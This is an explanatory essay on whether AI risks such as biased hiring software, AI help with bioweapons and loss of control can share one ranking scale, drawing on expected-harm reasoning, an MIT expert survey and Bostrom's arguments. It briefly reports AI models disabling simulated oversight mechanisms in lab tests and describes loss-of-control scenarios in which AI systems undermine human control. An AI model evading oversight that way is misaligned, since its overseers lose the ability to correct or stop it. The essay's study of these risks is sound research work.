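# Whether AI risks of different kinds should be ranked on a single scale

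## Near-term harms, long-term risks and what a common scale would measure

Risks from artificial intelligence (AI) range from present harms, such as discrimination, fraud and loss of privacy caused by systems already in use, to outcomes that have never happened and may never happen, such as human extinction. Governments, companies and research funders cannot give all of these the same attention, and people who study AI have disagreed since at least 2016 about which deserve the most. Much of the disagreement consists of claims that one risk is bigger than another, or dwarfs it. Such claims, when made about the whole field, presuppose a common scale, a single measure that gives every AI risk a value so that anyone can compare any two.

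### Three cases

Suppose an employer buys software that scores job applications. The software learned from the firm's records of years when it mostly hired men, and it marks women down. This example is invented, but *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a textbook chapter (Grey and Segerie, 2025), lists algorithmic bias in hiring among the documented harms of AI. It also cites the AI Incident Database, which records more than 1,000 occasions on which AI systems caused or nearly caused harm.

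A small group that wants to release a pathogen but lacks laboratory skill might use a general-purpose AI system, one that can do many kinds of task, to talk it through the steps that go wrong. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts, cites a study in which OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of specialists at troubleshooting virology protocols. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. How much this help matters in practice is unclear. One small recent trial found that AI helped substantially with harmless stand-in tasks, but larger studies would need to confirm this. Earlier trials, which were also small and tested older models, found little or no effect. A would-be attacker would still have to obtain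 equipment and regulated materials.

The last case is loss of control, which Bengio and colleagues define as a scenario in which one or more general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. This would require systems that can undermine human control, are inclined to do so, and are deployed where they have enough access to do damage. Based on evidence published before December 2025, Bengio and colleagues judged that the systems of the time lacked the necessary capabilities, although some models had disabled simulated oversight mechanisms in laboratory tests. Experts disagree widely about how likely this scenario is, with some considering human extinction a plausible result and others considering the whole scenario implausible.

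Which of the three risks is biggest depends on the measure. The hiring tool has the most damage on record, while loss of control has the worst possible outcome. Ranking them by expected harm, which takes probability into account, depends on numbers that nobody agrees on, so any of the three could come first.

### Hazard, risk and expected harm

Safety engineering has separate words for these senses. A harm is the damage done, such as the interview that a qualified woman does not get. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on how developers justify the claim that a system is safe, defines a hazard as a potential source of harm. The scoring software is a hazard even on a day when it treats every applicant fairly. Risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity, which is how bad the outcome would be if it happened. An engineered pandemic is equally severe whether its odds are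 one in a million or one in ten, but the risk is higher at one in ten.

Deciding what counts as a hazard can be harder than the definition suggests. Developers sometimes give a system an objective that only approximates what they want, an error called goal misspecification. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* treats this as a well-established hazard and asks whether it is a hazard in every system or only in one that is also superintelligent and scheming. Loss of control is for now a speculative hazard, meaning a possible source of harm that has not yet caused any and whose likelihood is disputed.

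Expected harm folds probability and severity into one number. The analyst lists the possible outcomes, multiplies the severity of each by its probability, and adds up the results:

expected harm = (p₁ × s₁) + (p₂ × s₂) + … + (pₙ × sₙ)

Suppose, using invented figures, that over some period there is a 1% chance of an attack with the weapon that kills 10,000 people and a 0.01% chance of one that kills 10 million. The expected harm is 100 deaths from the first and 1,000 from the second, or 1,100 in total. More than 90% of that total comes from the attack that is a hundred times less likely, which is why arguments about expected harm so often become arguments about very small probabilities.

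A catastrophic risk is a risk of very large harm from which humanity could recover, but authors differ on what counts as very large. Grey and Segerie set the threshold at harm affecting about 10% of the world's population. Other damage thresholds in the safety literature are far lower; *Clear, Compelling Arguments* quotes one of "billions of dollars in damages or thousands of deaths". An attack that killed 10,000 people would meet that threshold but fall far short of Grey and Segerie's, unless it also upended the lives of hundreds of millions. Anyone who calls such an attack a catastrophic risk should therefore state which threshold they are using.

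An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's future prospects. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, would narrow the term to extinction, since most of the current debate is about that. The broader sense suits loss of control better, because people might survive for centuries under AI systems they could no longer overrule. If a catastrophe is not existential, the survivors can rebuild and put better safeguards in place, but writers on both sides of the debate blur the line between catastrophic and existential risks. Swoboda and colleagues found Yoshua Bengio apparently using "catastrophic risk", "extreme risk" and "existential threat" as synonyms, and Aidan Gomez, a critic of the focus on extinction, doing the same with "existential threats", "doomsday scenarios" and "long-term risks".

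### Order and distance

If everyone agreed that loss of control would be worse than the weapon, and the weapon worse than the hiring tool, the result would be an ordinal scale, which gives only an order. Grey and Segerie reproduce a well-known example by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, a grid that grades a harm's severity as imperceptible, endurable or crushing, and its scope in steps from one person to nearly all future generations. A biased rejection is endurable and affects a limited group, while permanent loss of control might be crushing and affect everyone who would ever live. The grid doesn't determine how many endurable harms would weigh as much as one crushing harm. It also leaves some pairs unranked, such as a crushing harm to one town and an endurable harm to every later generation, which makes it what mathematicians call a partial order.

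On a cardinal scale, the distances between values are also meaningful, so one can take averages. Death counts are cardinal, since the step from 1,000 deaths to 2,000 is as large as the step from 5,000 to 6,000. Expected harm needs a cardinal scale of severity, because severity numbers that agree only on the order can produce opposite rankings. Suppose the hiring tool has a severity of 1, the weapon 2 and loss of control 3, with invented probabilities of 100%, 5% and 1%. The products are 1, 0.1 and 0.03, so the hiring tool ranks first. If the severities are instead 1, 50 and 1,000, the order of severity is the same, but the products are 1, 2.5 and 10, and the ranking is reversed.

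Ranking AI risks by expected harm requires a figure for how many times worse extinction is than discrimination, so agreeing that extinction is worse settles very little. Anyone who thinks the two harms are incommensurable, meaning that they have no common unit, will deny that such a figure exists.

### What "near-term" and "long-term" run together

Instead of using this vocabulary, much writing about AI sorts risks into near-term and long-term. The hiring tool then counts as near-term and loss of control as long-term, but the weapon fits neither category well. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, reviewed the definitions in use and found that authors switched criteria partway. A 2017 career guide by Miles Brundage, for instance, defined near-term issues by date, as those society is "grappling with today", and long-term issues by technology, as those that arise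 only or mainly with much more advanced AI. Prunkl and Whittlestone counted five questions that the two terms conflate. The answers for the three cases are as follows.

| Question | Hiring tool | Help with a weapon | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| When does it arise? | Now | Possibly now | Later, at a disputed date |
| What capability does it need? | Existing specialised software | Existing or somewhat better general-purpose models | Far more autonomy and evasion of oversight than models had in late 2025 |
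| How well do people understand it? | Documented cases | Benchmarks and a few trials | Laboratory hints and forecasts |
| How much is at stake? | Jobs and fair treatment for many individuals | Thousands to many millions of lives | Up to human extinction |
| How long do the effects last? | Months for one applicant, perhaps generations for a group | Years, with recovery likely in most versions | Permanently, in the worst versions |

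AI risks don't divide neatly into two camps, because the cases group differently depending on whether we compare capability, stakes or understanding. A biological weapon made with AI's help is close to the hiring tool on capability, since neither needs superintelligence, but its stakes are closer to those of loss of control. It falls between the two on how well we understand it, partly because researchers who test whether AI helps people make a pathogen may break weapons treaties or national security law, so they test harmless procedures instead.

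The row on duration is the hardest to fit into a debate that has only two categories, near-term and long-term. Prunkl and Whittlestone ask whether injustices that current algorithms perpetuate could have long-lasting and irreversible consequences for inequality. If a few vendors' scoring tools shut the same people out of work across an entire labour market, the effects might outlast the software by decades, which would make them a long-term impact of a near-term capability.

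Loss of control can also share some features of near-term risks. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes a gradual route in which AI systems slowly accrue economic, cultural and governmental influence, a process that could begin before any single very advanced machine exists. Researchers can increasingly study the risk by examining what models are able and inclined to do, but as of August 2026, the *Singapore Consensus* described assessment of the risk as "much more of a predictive pursuit than an empirical science".

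Prunkl and Whittlestone reduce the five questions to four dimensions (capabilities, impacts, certainty and extremity) and treat each as a spectrum. They grant that the dimensions are not independent. Someone who wants to work on the largest harms often has to accept speculation, which probably explains why the two-camp picture seems right at first glance. But that picture leads people to misread one another. In 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni argued against Bostrom's warnings about superintelligence by citing a survey in which experts did not expect it soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument never depended on superintelligence coming soon. On Prunkl and Whittlestone's reading, the argument over dates obscures a more worthwhile disagreement, since Etzioni and Bostrom mostly differed over how important and tractable it was to work on the problem in advance.

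People can also set the same priority for different reasons. One researcher might study hiring bias because she thinks society owes most to its worst-off members, and another because he thinks advanced AI is too far away to study usefully. New evidence of rapid progress should lead him to reconsider his priority but might not change hers.

### Mapping, ranking and setting priorities

A common scale matters for ranking risks from greatest to least. Mapping doesn't need one, because it describes and classifies risks and the links between them without ordering them by size. It often relies on a taxonomy, a system of categories. Bengio and colleagues sort risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. The weapon belongs under malicious use and loss of control under malfunctions, but these placements don't imply that either risk is larger.

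Setting priorities means deciding what to work on first or most, and this too can be done without a ranking. The hiring tool is missing from Bengio and colleagues' categories because the 2026 edition covers only risks at the frontier of AI capabilities. It dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, which the 2025 edition had covered. The editors explained that uncertainty is greatest at the frontier and that other bodies are assessing the broader concerns. They did not claim that discrimination does less harm. AI developers do something similar when they adopt a risk threshold, a limit that triggers particular safeguards once a model exceeds it. Anthropic released its Claude Opus 4 model under stricter protections because it could not rule out that the model had reached a threshold for help with weapons, a decision that did not require comparing that danger with biased hiring.

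Even a perfect ranking of risks by expected harm would not be enough to set priorities. If two risks had the same expected harm but one cost a tenth as much to reduce, most people would start with that one.

### The quarrel of 2023

Public debate about AI in the spring of 2023 mixed ranking risks with setting priorities. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, which called for making the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". Goudarzi (2023) counted more than 350 signatories at its launch, including the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The statement set a priority without ranking the risks, but the headline of the accompanying *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) described the risk as "on Scale with Nuclear War", which is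 a claim about size. The release also called it crucial to address the harms that people already feel. A day later, *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) objected that a global priority has to be urgent as well as important, and questioned whether extinction from AI was as urgent as a pandemic still under way. By July, the journal *Nature* had run an editorial urging people to stop talking about tomorrow's doomsday when AI poses risks today, a line that Price and Connelly (2023) quoted in their reply, *Nature and the Machines*. Brauner and Chan (2023), in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, wanted people to discuss both present risks and possible doomsday.

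The debate has four main positions. Some people want to rank every AI risk, from hiring tools to loss of control, on one list by likelihood and severity. Others put existential risk first because, they argue, nobody can learn from a mistake that ends human history. A third group puts present harms first, arguing that people are already suffering them and that the evidence for them is far better than any forecast. A fourth would map how risks arise and what they contribute to, without ranking them.

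## The case for ranking all AI risks by likelihood and severity

The case for ranking all AI risks on one list starts from limited resources. A regulator with forty inspectors, for example, must decide how many will audit hiring software and how many will check how developers keep their models from helping bioterrorists. People who favour a ranking want that decision to rest on stated estimates of how likely each harm is and how bad it would be. They fear that it will otherwise follow the news or the wishes of the best-connected lobby.

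### The argument in five premises

The full argument has five premises:

1. Money, staff and attention are limited.
2. Any way of dividing them amounts to a ranking of the risks, and an explicit ranking has the advantage that other people can check it.
3. People can estimate the probabilities well enough to compare the risks.
4. Severity fits on one scale, whatever the type of harm.
5. The risks are separate enough to rank one by one.

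If all five premises hold, governments, companies and funders should rank AI risks on a common scale and let the ranking guide their spending. Hardly anyone denies that resources are limited. Critics dispute each of the other four, although each has a reasonable defence.

One argument for a single scale is that any allocation of money already amounts to a ranking. Suppose a foundation gives $9 million to research on loss of control and $1 million to research on hiring bias, while its director insists that she would never rank the two. Her budget still treats them unequally, and a critic cannot challenge reasons she hasn't given. If she had published the probabilities and severities behind the split, the critic could point out any that were wrong. But her budget may not reflect a ranking of the risks. She might believe that hiring bias is the bigger risk and still spend less on it, because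 a few cheap audits would prevent most of it or because another foundation already pays for them.

Ranking risks requires less precise probability estimates than forecasting them does. Someone who puts one risk at 20% and an equally severe one at 1% will have the order right even if the first figure is ten times too high. Refusing to estimate probabilities doesn't remove the guesswork, because a regulator still has to decide where to send inspectors. Critics reply that nobody has a track record of predicting unprecedented events, so the errors could be much larger than tenfold.

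Defenders of ranking risks by severity can point out that public bodies already put unlike harms on one scale. Courts, for example, award money for both a lost limb and a ruined reputation. But a court has to name a figure to close the case, and critics deny that its awards show the two losses can be measured in the same unit.

Ranking risks one by one also assumes that the size of each doesn't depend on the others. Some overlap is tolerable. Doctors, for example, can rank causes of death even though diabetes makes heart disease more likely. But if one AI risk does most of its damage by making others worse, its size depends on theirs, and measuring each separately will count some of the same deaths twice.

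Narrower rankings could still work even if these objections succeed. A bank can rank types of AI-enabled fraud by money lost because it has records of past losses, a single unit and reasonably distinct cases. The argument for one list depends on the same conditions holding across the whole field, from hiring tools to loss of control.

### What official guidance supports

Standard guidance on managing risk supports the early steps of the argument. *Framing Risk* (2023), a chapter of the AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines risk as a combination of probability and severity, as safety engineers do. NIST says that trying to eliminate every risk can waste scarce resources, and that organisations should give the most urgent attention to the risks they judge highest.

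The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes a more general standard, *Risk management* (2018), for any organisation and any kind of risk. It advises managers to take account of limits on their resources, consider both the likelihood and the magnitude of consequences, and write plans that state the order in which they will treat risks. It also advises them to record and communicate the results of their evaluation, which is close to the idea that other people can check an explicit ranking.

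Neither document goes as far as the five-premise argument. NIST's advice about the highest risks concerns an organisation's own systems in a given context of use. A bank that follows it would compare the ways its loan-scoring software might fail, which is a much smaller task than comparing discrimination with extinction for the whole world. NIST also says that development and deployment should stop when severe harms are already occurring or catastrophic risks are present, but it does not rank either condition above the other.

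*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) cites both documents as grounds for ranking AI risks. It summarises ISO as advising organisations to prioritise risks by likelihood-weighted impact and then allocate effort in proportion to expected harm, but the standard contains no such rule about proportion. ISO tells organisations to compare each risk with criteria set in advance, then choose treatments by weighing the benefits against cost, effort and disadvantages. Comparing a risk with these criteria shows an organisation whether to act on it without comparing it with other risks.

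NIST and ISO guidance on measurement gives this argument little support. NIST finds no consensus on robust ways to measure AI risk, and says that being unable to measure a risk doesn't show that it is either high or low. ISO concedes that highly uncertain events can be hard to quantify, which can be a problem when the consequences are severe. It also asks organisations to decide how they will handle combinations and sequences of risks. Both texts may change, since NIST is updating its framework and ISO has a third edition of its standard in draft.

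### How 272 experts rated 24 risks

The most developed attempt to rank the whole field is a study by Saeri and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the University of Queensland, published in June 2026. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia funded it and reviewed its design, but Saeri and colleagues say the bank did not influence the data or the analysis.

The team used the Delphi method, in which experts answer questions anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and then answer again. Anonymity makes it easier to disagree with a famous colleague, and answering a second time helps separate real disagreements from those caused by a misread definition.

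The panel consisted of 272 experts from 37 countries. To qualify, a person needed at least two years in a relevant job or at least three substantial research contributions on AI governance and risk. The team recruited participants through direct invitations, referrals from other participants, professional networks, and a public self-nomination form. Of the 826 people invited directly or through referrals, 163 completed the survey.

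The experts gave their initial ratings in the first round, in September 2025, and could explain them if they wished. In October, they saw histograms of the panel's answers along with the anonymous comments, and could revise their own ratings. The team repeated this in November. In all, 214 experts, or 79%, completed all three rounds.

The 24 risks include toxic content, environmental harm, cyberattacks and the concentration of power. They came from the MIT AI Risk Repository, which sorts risks from earlier frameworks into categories. The hiring tool from the previous section would fall under unfair discrimination. Most versions of loss of control would fall under "AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values", or misalignment for short. Experts rated the severity of only the risks they said they knew about.

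For each of those risks, an expert distributed 100 points over five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level of harm was by 2030. They did this for two scenarios. Under business as usual, organisations and governments continue their existing practices without adding any measures specific to AI. Under pragmatic mitigations, they make practical and cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. The team kept the second description short because it worried that a concrete figure, such as a share of national income, would anchor the experts' answers. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts may therefore have had quite different policies in mind.

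For example, one anonymous participant rated unfair discrimination under business as usual by putting 70 points on substantial harm and 30 on severe harm, because AI systems for hiring, credit, insurance and criminal justice were spreading without adequate safeguards. The expert lowered these figures to 60 and 20 under pragmatic mitigations, and expected audits and human oversight to help but employers and others to apply them unevenly.

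To compare risks, the researchers reduced each distribution to its mean severity. They calculated this like expected harm, but with level numbers from 1 to 5 in place of deaths or dollars, which treats the levels as evenly spaced. *Severity × Likelihood*, a page from MIT FutureTech, the MIT research group behind the study, gives the example of a risk with 20% on negligible harm, 30% on minor, 30% on substantial, 15% on severe and 5% on catastrophic, which has a mean severity of 2.55. The answer on discrimination has a mean severity of (0.7 × 3) + (0.3 × 4), or 3.3.

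### What counts as catastrophic

The experts worked from a table that defined each level for ten areas of harm. The researchers adapted the table from a framework by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank in Washington, and from work by Simon Mylius, a researcher at MIT FutureTech. Four of the areas are listed below.

| Level | Deaths and injuries | Financial loss | Democratic norms | Privacy |
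|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | Minor injuries at most | Under $10,000 | Slight irregularities at most | A contained breach of basic data at most |
| 2. Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference, widespread misinformation campaigns | Identifiable data on up to 1,000 people |
| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression, weakened democratic institutions | Identifiable data on up to 1 million people |
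| 4. Severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million | $100 million to $10 billion | Breakdown of institutions, authoritarian takeover | From a breach affecting over 1 million people to a society-wide collapse of privacy |
| 5. Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion to over $10 trillion | Global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in | A total surveillance state or global loss of privacy |

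Most of the risks could do several kinds of damage at once. According to MIT FutureTech, the rule was to rate such risks at the highest level that any one type of harm reached. Suppose criminals use AI to write malware that costs companies $5 billion and exposes the records of 900,000 people, but kills nobody. The attack is negligible in the first column, severe in the second and substantial in the fourth, so it counts as severe.

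Under this rule, experts don't have to add lost privacy to lost money. They still rely on the table to compare the two, because harms in the same row count as equally bad. The row for severe harm, for example, includes both an authoritarian takeover and a financial loss of $100 million.

The rule also lets an expert base a rating on whichever harm is easiest to count. Another participant who rated discrimination argued mostly in terms of deaths and money, predicting that even with pragmatic mitigations it would cause at least 100 deaths over the five years and that keeping the damage below $20 billion a year would be hard. The table has a column for unequal treatment, which counts widespread or institutionalised discrimination as substantial and apartheid-like conditions as severe, but the expert didn't use it in the published comment. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that participants may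 have focused on one area of harm over others.

### What the panel found

Five risks had the highest mean severity under business as usual. The final column gives the average probability experts assigned to catastrophic harm by 2030.

| Risk | Mean severity (out of 5) | Probability of catastrophe (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9 to 26.4) |
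| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0 to 21.6) |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1 to 27.5) |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1 to 24.8) |
| False or misleading information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9 to 18.1) |

"Competitive dynamics" refers to races between developers or states that lead them to release unsafe systems. "False information" here covers only what AI systems generate or spread inadvertently, because deliberate disinformation has its own category.

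The panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% probability of catastrophe. These figures are high partly because a loss of $100 billion counts as a catastrophe, even with no deaths. Forecasting tournaments that set the threshold at 800 million deaths produced estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% for the same period. The panel's 10% therefore does not mean a 10% chance of the population-scale disaster that Grey and Segerie call catastrophic.

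It would also be a mistake to combine the 18 figures. If each risk had a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe, and all were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be about 85%. Saeri and colleagues warn against reading the results this way because they never asked for a joint probability and they expect catastrophic outcomes to be correlated.

Pragmatic mitigations lowered the mean severity of every risk by 0.36 to 0.53 points. Five risks still had more than a 10% probability of catastrophe: dangerous capabilities (12%), weapons and cyberattacks (12%), environmental harm (12%), power centralisation (11%), and inequality and unemployment (11%). All 24 risks still had at least a 5% probability. Among the top five before mitigation, competitive dynamics fell furthest, from 16.6% to 7%.

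The study doesn't establish that a large fall in a risk means funders would do a lot of good by spending money on it. Experts may have thought that some risks were easier to reduce, or that work on them was already under way, but a risk that starts higher also has more room to fall. Saeri and colleagues say that their design cannot separate these explanations.

Besides rating severity, experts judged that AI users and members of the public were the most vulnerable to most of the risks, and that developers of general-purpose AI and governance bodies had the most responsibility for addressing them. They judged information, finance and national security to be the most exposed sectors. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the project's website, concludes that risks of this size need substantial mitigation, enforced rules and, in some cases, international coordination.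 It argues that many established frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable, and cites dam safety guidelines in support. That argument depends on several risks being large, and would be just as strong if the top five came in the opposite order.

### How firm the order is

Only 0.05 points separate first place from fifth on a scale that spans four points, and three risks tie at 3.49 to two decimal places. The confidence intervals also overlap, even those for dangerous capabilities and false information, which have the highest and lowest probabilities of catastrophe in the table. The team calculated these intervals by resampling the experts' answers many times and measuring how much the average moved. The intervals show how far the figures might shift with a different set of similar experts, but they don't capture errors that most such experts share.

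The order also depends on which number one ranks by. Take two invented risks:

- The first has a 10% chance of minor harm, 40% of substantial, 40% of severe and 10% of catastrophic. Its mean severity is 3.5.
- The second has a 10% chance of negligible harm, 15% of minor, 25% of substantial, 20% of severe and 30% of catastrophic. Its mean severity is 3.45.

The first risk has a higher mean severity, although the second is three times as likely to end in catastrophe. The real results show a similar pattern. Competitive dynamics tied for first place on mean severity but had a lower probability of catastrophe than power centralisation. Misalignment had about a 17% probability of catastrophe and governance failure about 14%, both higher than the 12.8% for false information, yet only false information made the top five.

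Whether to rank risks by mean severity or by probability of catastrophe depends on the reader's goal, not on the data. Mean severity suits someone who wants to reduce harm of every size, while the probability of catastrophe suits someone who mainly wants to avoid the worst outcomes. The researchers have used both. Their paper leads with the top five risks by mean severity, but by default the severity chart in MIT's *Delphi findings* sorts risks by probability of catastrophe.

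The order was different when experts were asked which risks concerned them most over the next five years. Every expert saw all 24 risks and chose up to three. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8% of experts, followed by power centralisation (23.5%) and disinformation and influence (22.1%). Dangerous capabilities and loss of consensus reality, in which personalised misinformation leaves people without a shared picture of the world, tied at 21.6%. Only three of these five risks are also in the top five by severity.

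The largest mismatch was for overreliance, which ranked 8th among top concerns but 20th by severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that people may overrate risks outside their expertise because those risks are more salient, or that the severity table leaves out some of what worries them. The second explanation is quite plausible here, because the study's definition of overreliance includes emotional dependence on AI systems and weaker social ties, but none of the ten areas of harm covers psychological or social wellbeing. An expert concerned mainly about loneliness among teenagers would have had no obvious place in the table to record that harm.

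### Who rated what

Saeri and colleagues chose AI risk specialists because generalist forecasters would probably not know enough to tell 24 technical categories apart. But the specialists had no track record of accurate prediction, and earlier research has found that domain experts often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do. People who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may also be more worried than their colleagues. Asking them only about the subjects they had chosen to specialise in could have raised their estimates further.

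The panel's makeup varied by risk, with 163 people rating the lack of transparency in AI systems and only 34 rating environmental harm, one of the five risks that stayed above 10% after mitigation. The ranking places environmental harm above misalignment in that scenario by comparing the opinions of those 34 people with those of about 125, some of whom rated both. If environmental specialists use the word "catastrophic" more freely than misalignment specialists do, the ranking will reflect this difference in usage as well as the risks. About 79% of the panel came from Europe or North America, so it is also unclear how well the results represent experts elsewhere.

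After three rounds of discussion, the experts' typical scores clustered around substantial harm, but they still disagreed sharply about the probability of catastrophe. On misalignment, one participant doubted that current AI tools could form their own goals, while others thought that a failure, though unlikely, might be very sudden. The averages in the table don't show this disagreement, because the mean is 17% whether everyone says 17% or half the panel says 0% and half says 34%.

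For vulnerability and responsibility, the team counted a rating as a consensus only if at least 90% of answers fell within one point of the median. It set no such test for severity because experts gave distributions rather than single ratings. Saeri and colleagues present the severity figures as summaries of expert belief, not as calibrated frequencies. Peter Slattery, a member of the core team, told Burnham in *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts*, "We're not saying these things are definitely going to happen".

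### What the scale and the categories leave out

The authors doubt that the levels match across types of harm. For example, the table puts authoritarian lock-in, meaning a dictatorship that nobody can ever remove, at the same level as more than 1 million deaths, but they say it might belong closer to 100 million. They adjusted the scale after testing it on six experts before the survey, but they think settling the levels properly would take a separate Delphi study.

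That pilot also led to a gap between the levels for financial loss. Catastrophic loss originally began at $10 billion. The pilot experts considered this too low, and some AI-related risks, such as cybercrime, already do more damage than that each year. The team therefore raised the threshold to $100 billion but left the ceiling for severe loss at $10 billion, so a loss of $50 billion now belongs to no level. Two experts who both expected that loss could reasonably have rated it differently, one as severe and the other as catastrophic.

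AI welfare, the possibility that AI systems themselves could come to harm, hardly fitted the scale, because all ten areas describe harm to people, their institutions, property or surroundings. The researchers told participants to use the column on human and civil rights and adjust it where appropriate. Several said their ratings reflected confusion about the question more than a view of the risk's importance. Saeri and colleagues therefore left AI welfare out of the main figures and asked readers not to treat its low ratings as a judgment of its importance. Their statement that all 24 risks kept at least a 5% chance of catastrophe still includes it, however. Because the areas focus on people, the scale probably undercounts harm to animals too.

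The categories also overlap. If an AI system helped a small group make a pathogen, the case would fall under weapons and cyberattacks because people misused the system, and under dangerous capabilities because the system was able to help. Those two risks have the study's highest probabilities of catastrophe, at 21.0% and 21.5%, and both figures presumably include some of the same imagined attacks. Competitive dynamics, or a race between developers, kills nobody directly, and Slattery told Burnham that it is "an instrumental risk that creates other risks". Its score must therefore include damage that also counts towards the scores of those other risks. A government allocating money by this list would have to decide whether slowing the race was one item on it or a way of dealing with several others.

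The study also does not measure tractability, or how much a given effort would reduce a risk. The authors say they ranked risks by perceived danger and did not compare the costs and benefits of dealing with them. A risk that looks catastrophic and almost impossible to reduce may call for a different response from a moderate one that is easy to fix.

Finally, the severity scale stops at 5. A pandemic that killed two million people, a pandemic that killed everyone, and a $100 billion financial loss with no deaths would all score 5. Someone who believes that extinction is thousands of times worse than any recoverable disaster cannot record that belief on this scale.

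## The case for putting existential risk first, and what that leaves out

People who put existential risk first think that capping severity at 5, as the MIT study does, hides the most important difference between AI risks. They still multiply probability by severity, but they remove the upper limit and count everyone who would live in the future if humanity survived. Existential risk then scores so far above the other risks that their order hardly matters.

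### Counting future lives

In 1984, the philosopher Derek Parfit compared a war that kills 99% of humanity with one that kills everyone. He thought the second would be many times worse, even though it would kill only slightly more people, because it would also prevent all the lives that could have followed.

Bostrom put numbers on this idea in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013). He assumed that Earth will stay habitable for another billion years and can support at least a billion people at a time. If each person lives for about a century, that makes 10 million centuries with a billion lives in each, or 10¹⁶ lives. He then supposed that someone could reduce existential risk by one millionth of one percentage point, which is one chance in 100 million:

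10¹⁶ lives × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸ lives

In expectation, this tiny reduction is worth as much as saving 100 million people. Bostrom considered 10¹⁶ a conservative figure because it leaves out space settlement and digital minds. Even with that figure, stopping a pandemic certain to kill 10 million people would be worth only a tenth as much.

The calculation treats a life that might never begin as equal to one already under way, and some philosophers reject this because they don't think creating extra people makes the world better. It also assumes that a tiny chance of an enormous benefit is worth exactly its probability times its size, and that humanity will survive for the full billion years if it escapes this danger. Critics have attacked both assumptions without disputing the value of future people.

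### A lower bar for larger dangers

A more modest argument doesn't appeal to future generations. In *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), a successor to his paper with Connelly, the philosopher Huw Price defends a rule of ordinary safety work that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. Emergency rooms, for example, examine many people who turn out not to be having a heart attack, because missing a real one is much worse than a false alarm. By the same rule, setting aside the risk of extinction from AI requires much stronger evidence than investigating it does.

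Price uses commercial aviation to suggest how low the acceptable risk should be. There are about 100,000 flights a day and three serious accidents a year, or roughly one accident for every 10 million flights. He offers this rate as a very crude upper limit on the risk that people should accept from a technology that could kill everyone. It is crude partly because airlines repeat the same kind of trip millions of times, and it isn't clear what counts as one trip for AI. But the lowest figure from the forecasting tournaments in the previous section, 0.01% for a disaster that kills 800 million people, is a thousand times higher than his limit. Extinction would be less likely than such a disaster, but it would have to be more than a thousand times less likely to fall below the limit.

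A risk that clears the bar deserves attention, but not necessarily the most attention. Price also applies the rule to much smaller disasters, such as the 1986 explosion of the Space Shuttle *Challenger*, which killed its crew of seven after managers overruled engineers who had warned that cold weather could make its seals fail. An AI-assisted pandemic that killed 10 million people would also clear a fairly low bar, so Price's argument supports work on extinction without showing that it should come first.

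### When tiny probabilities win

Bostrom's stronger conclusion has an awkward consequence. If a one-in-100-million chance of securing 10¹⁶ lives is better than saving 10 million people for certain, then so is a one-in-a-trillion chance of securing a large enough number of lives. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, called this problem "Pascal's mugging". A stranger asks for your wallet and promises an astronomical reward in return. However little you trust him, he can promise enough to outweigh your doubt.

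Philosophers call the willingness to accept such trade-offs fanaticism. Russell (2021), in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, defines it as the view that, however good an outcome is, a tiny chance of a sufficiently better one is preferable, and however bad an outcome is, a tiny chance of a sufficiently worse one is worse. *In defence of fanaticism* compares malaria prevention with speculative research that has a minuscule chance of creating a vast number of blissful lives. If that number is large enough, the research has the higher expected value even when spending the money on malaria prevention would certainly save a billion people.

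Price replies that the objection is irrelevant to AI, because the claimed probabilities of disaster are far from tiny. That answers the objection to his own argument, but only partly answers it for Bostrom's, which multiplies the stakes by the change in risk from an action. A foundation might put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10% and still expect a particular grant to lower it by only one in 100 million. Such small effects are not always a reason for suspicion, since few people consider it fanatical to vote in a national election, even though a single vote is very unlikely to decide the result.

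A practical response is to require more evidence before trusting the product of probability and impact. *Fundamental Physics, Existential Risks and Human Futures* (2026) calls for a lower bound on the probability, an upper bound on the impact, and a search for other hypotheses whose products are as large or larger. That search matters for AI because vast stakes can appear on both sides. Someone who wants to slow AI down can cite the chance that it kills everyone, and an opponent can cite the chance that AI would have prevented an equally deadly engineered plague. If neither chance has a reliable lower bound, the size of the stakes doesn't help a government decide whether to slow AI down.

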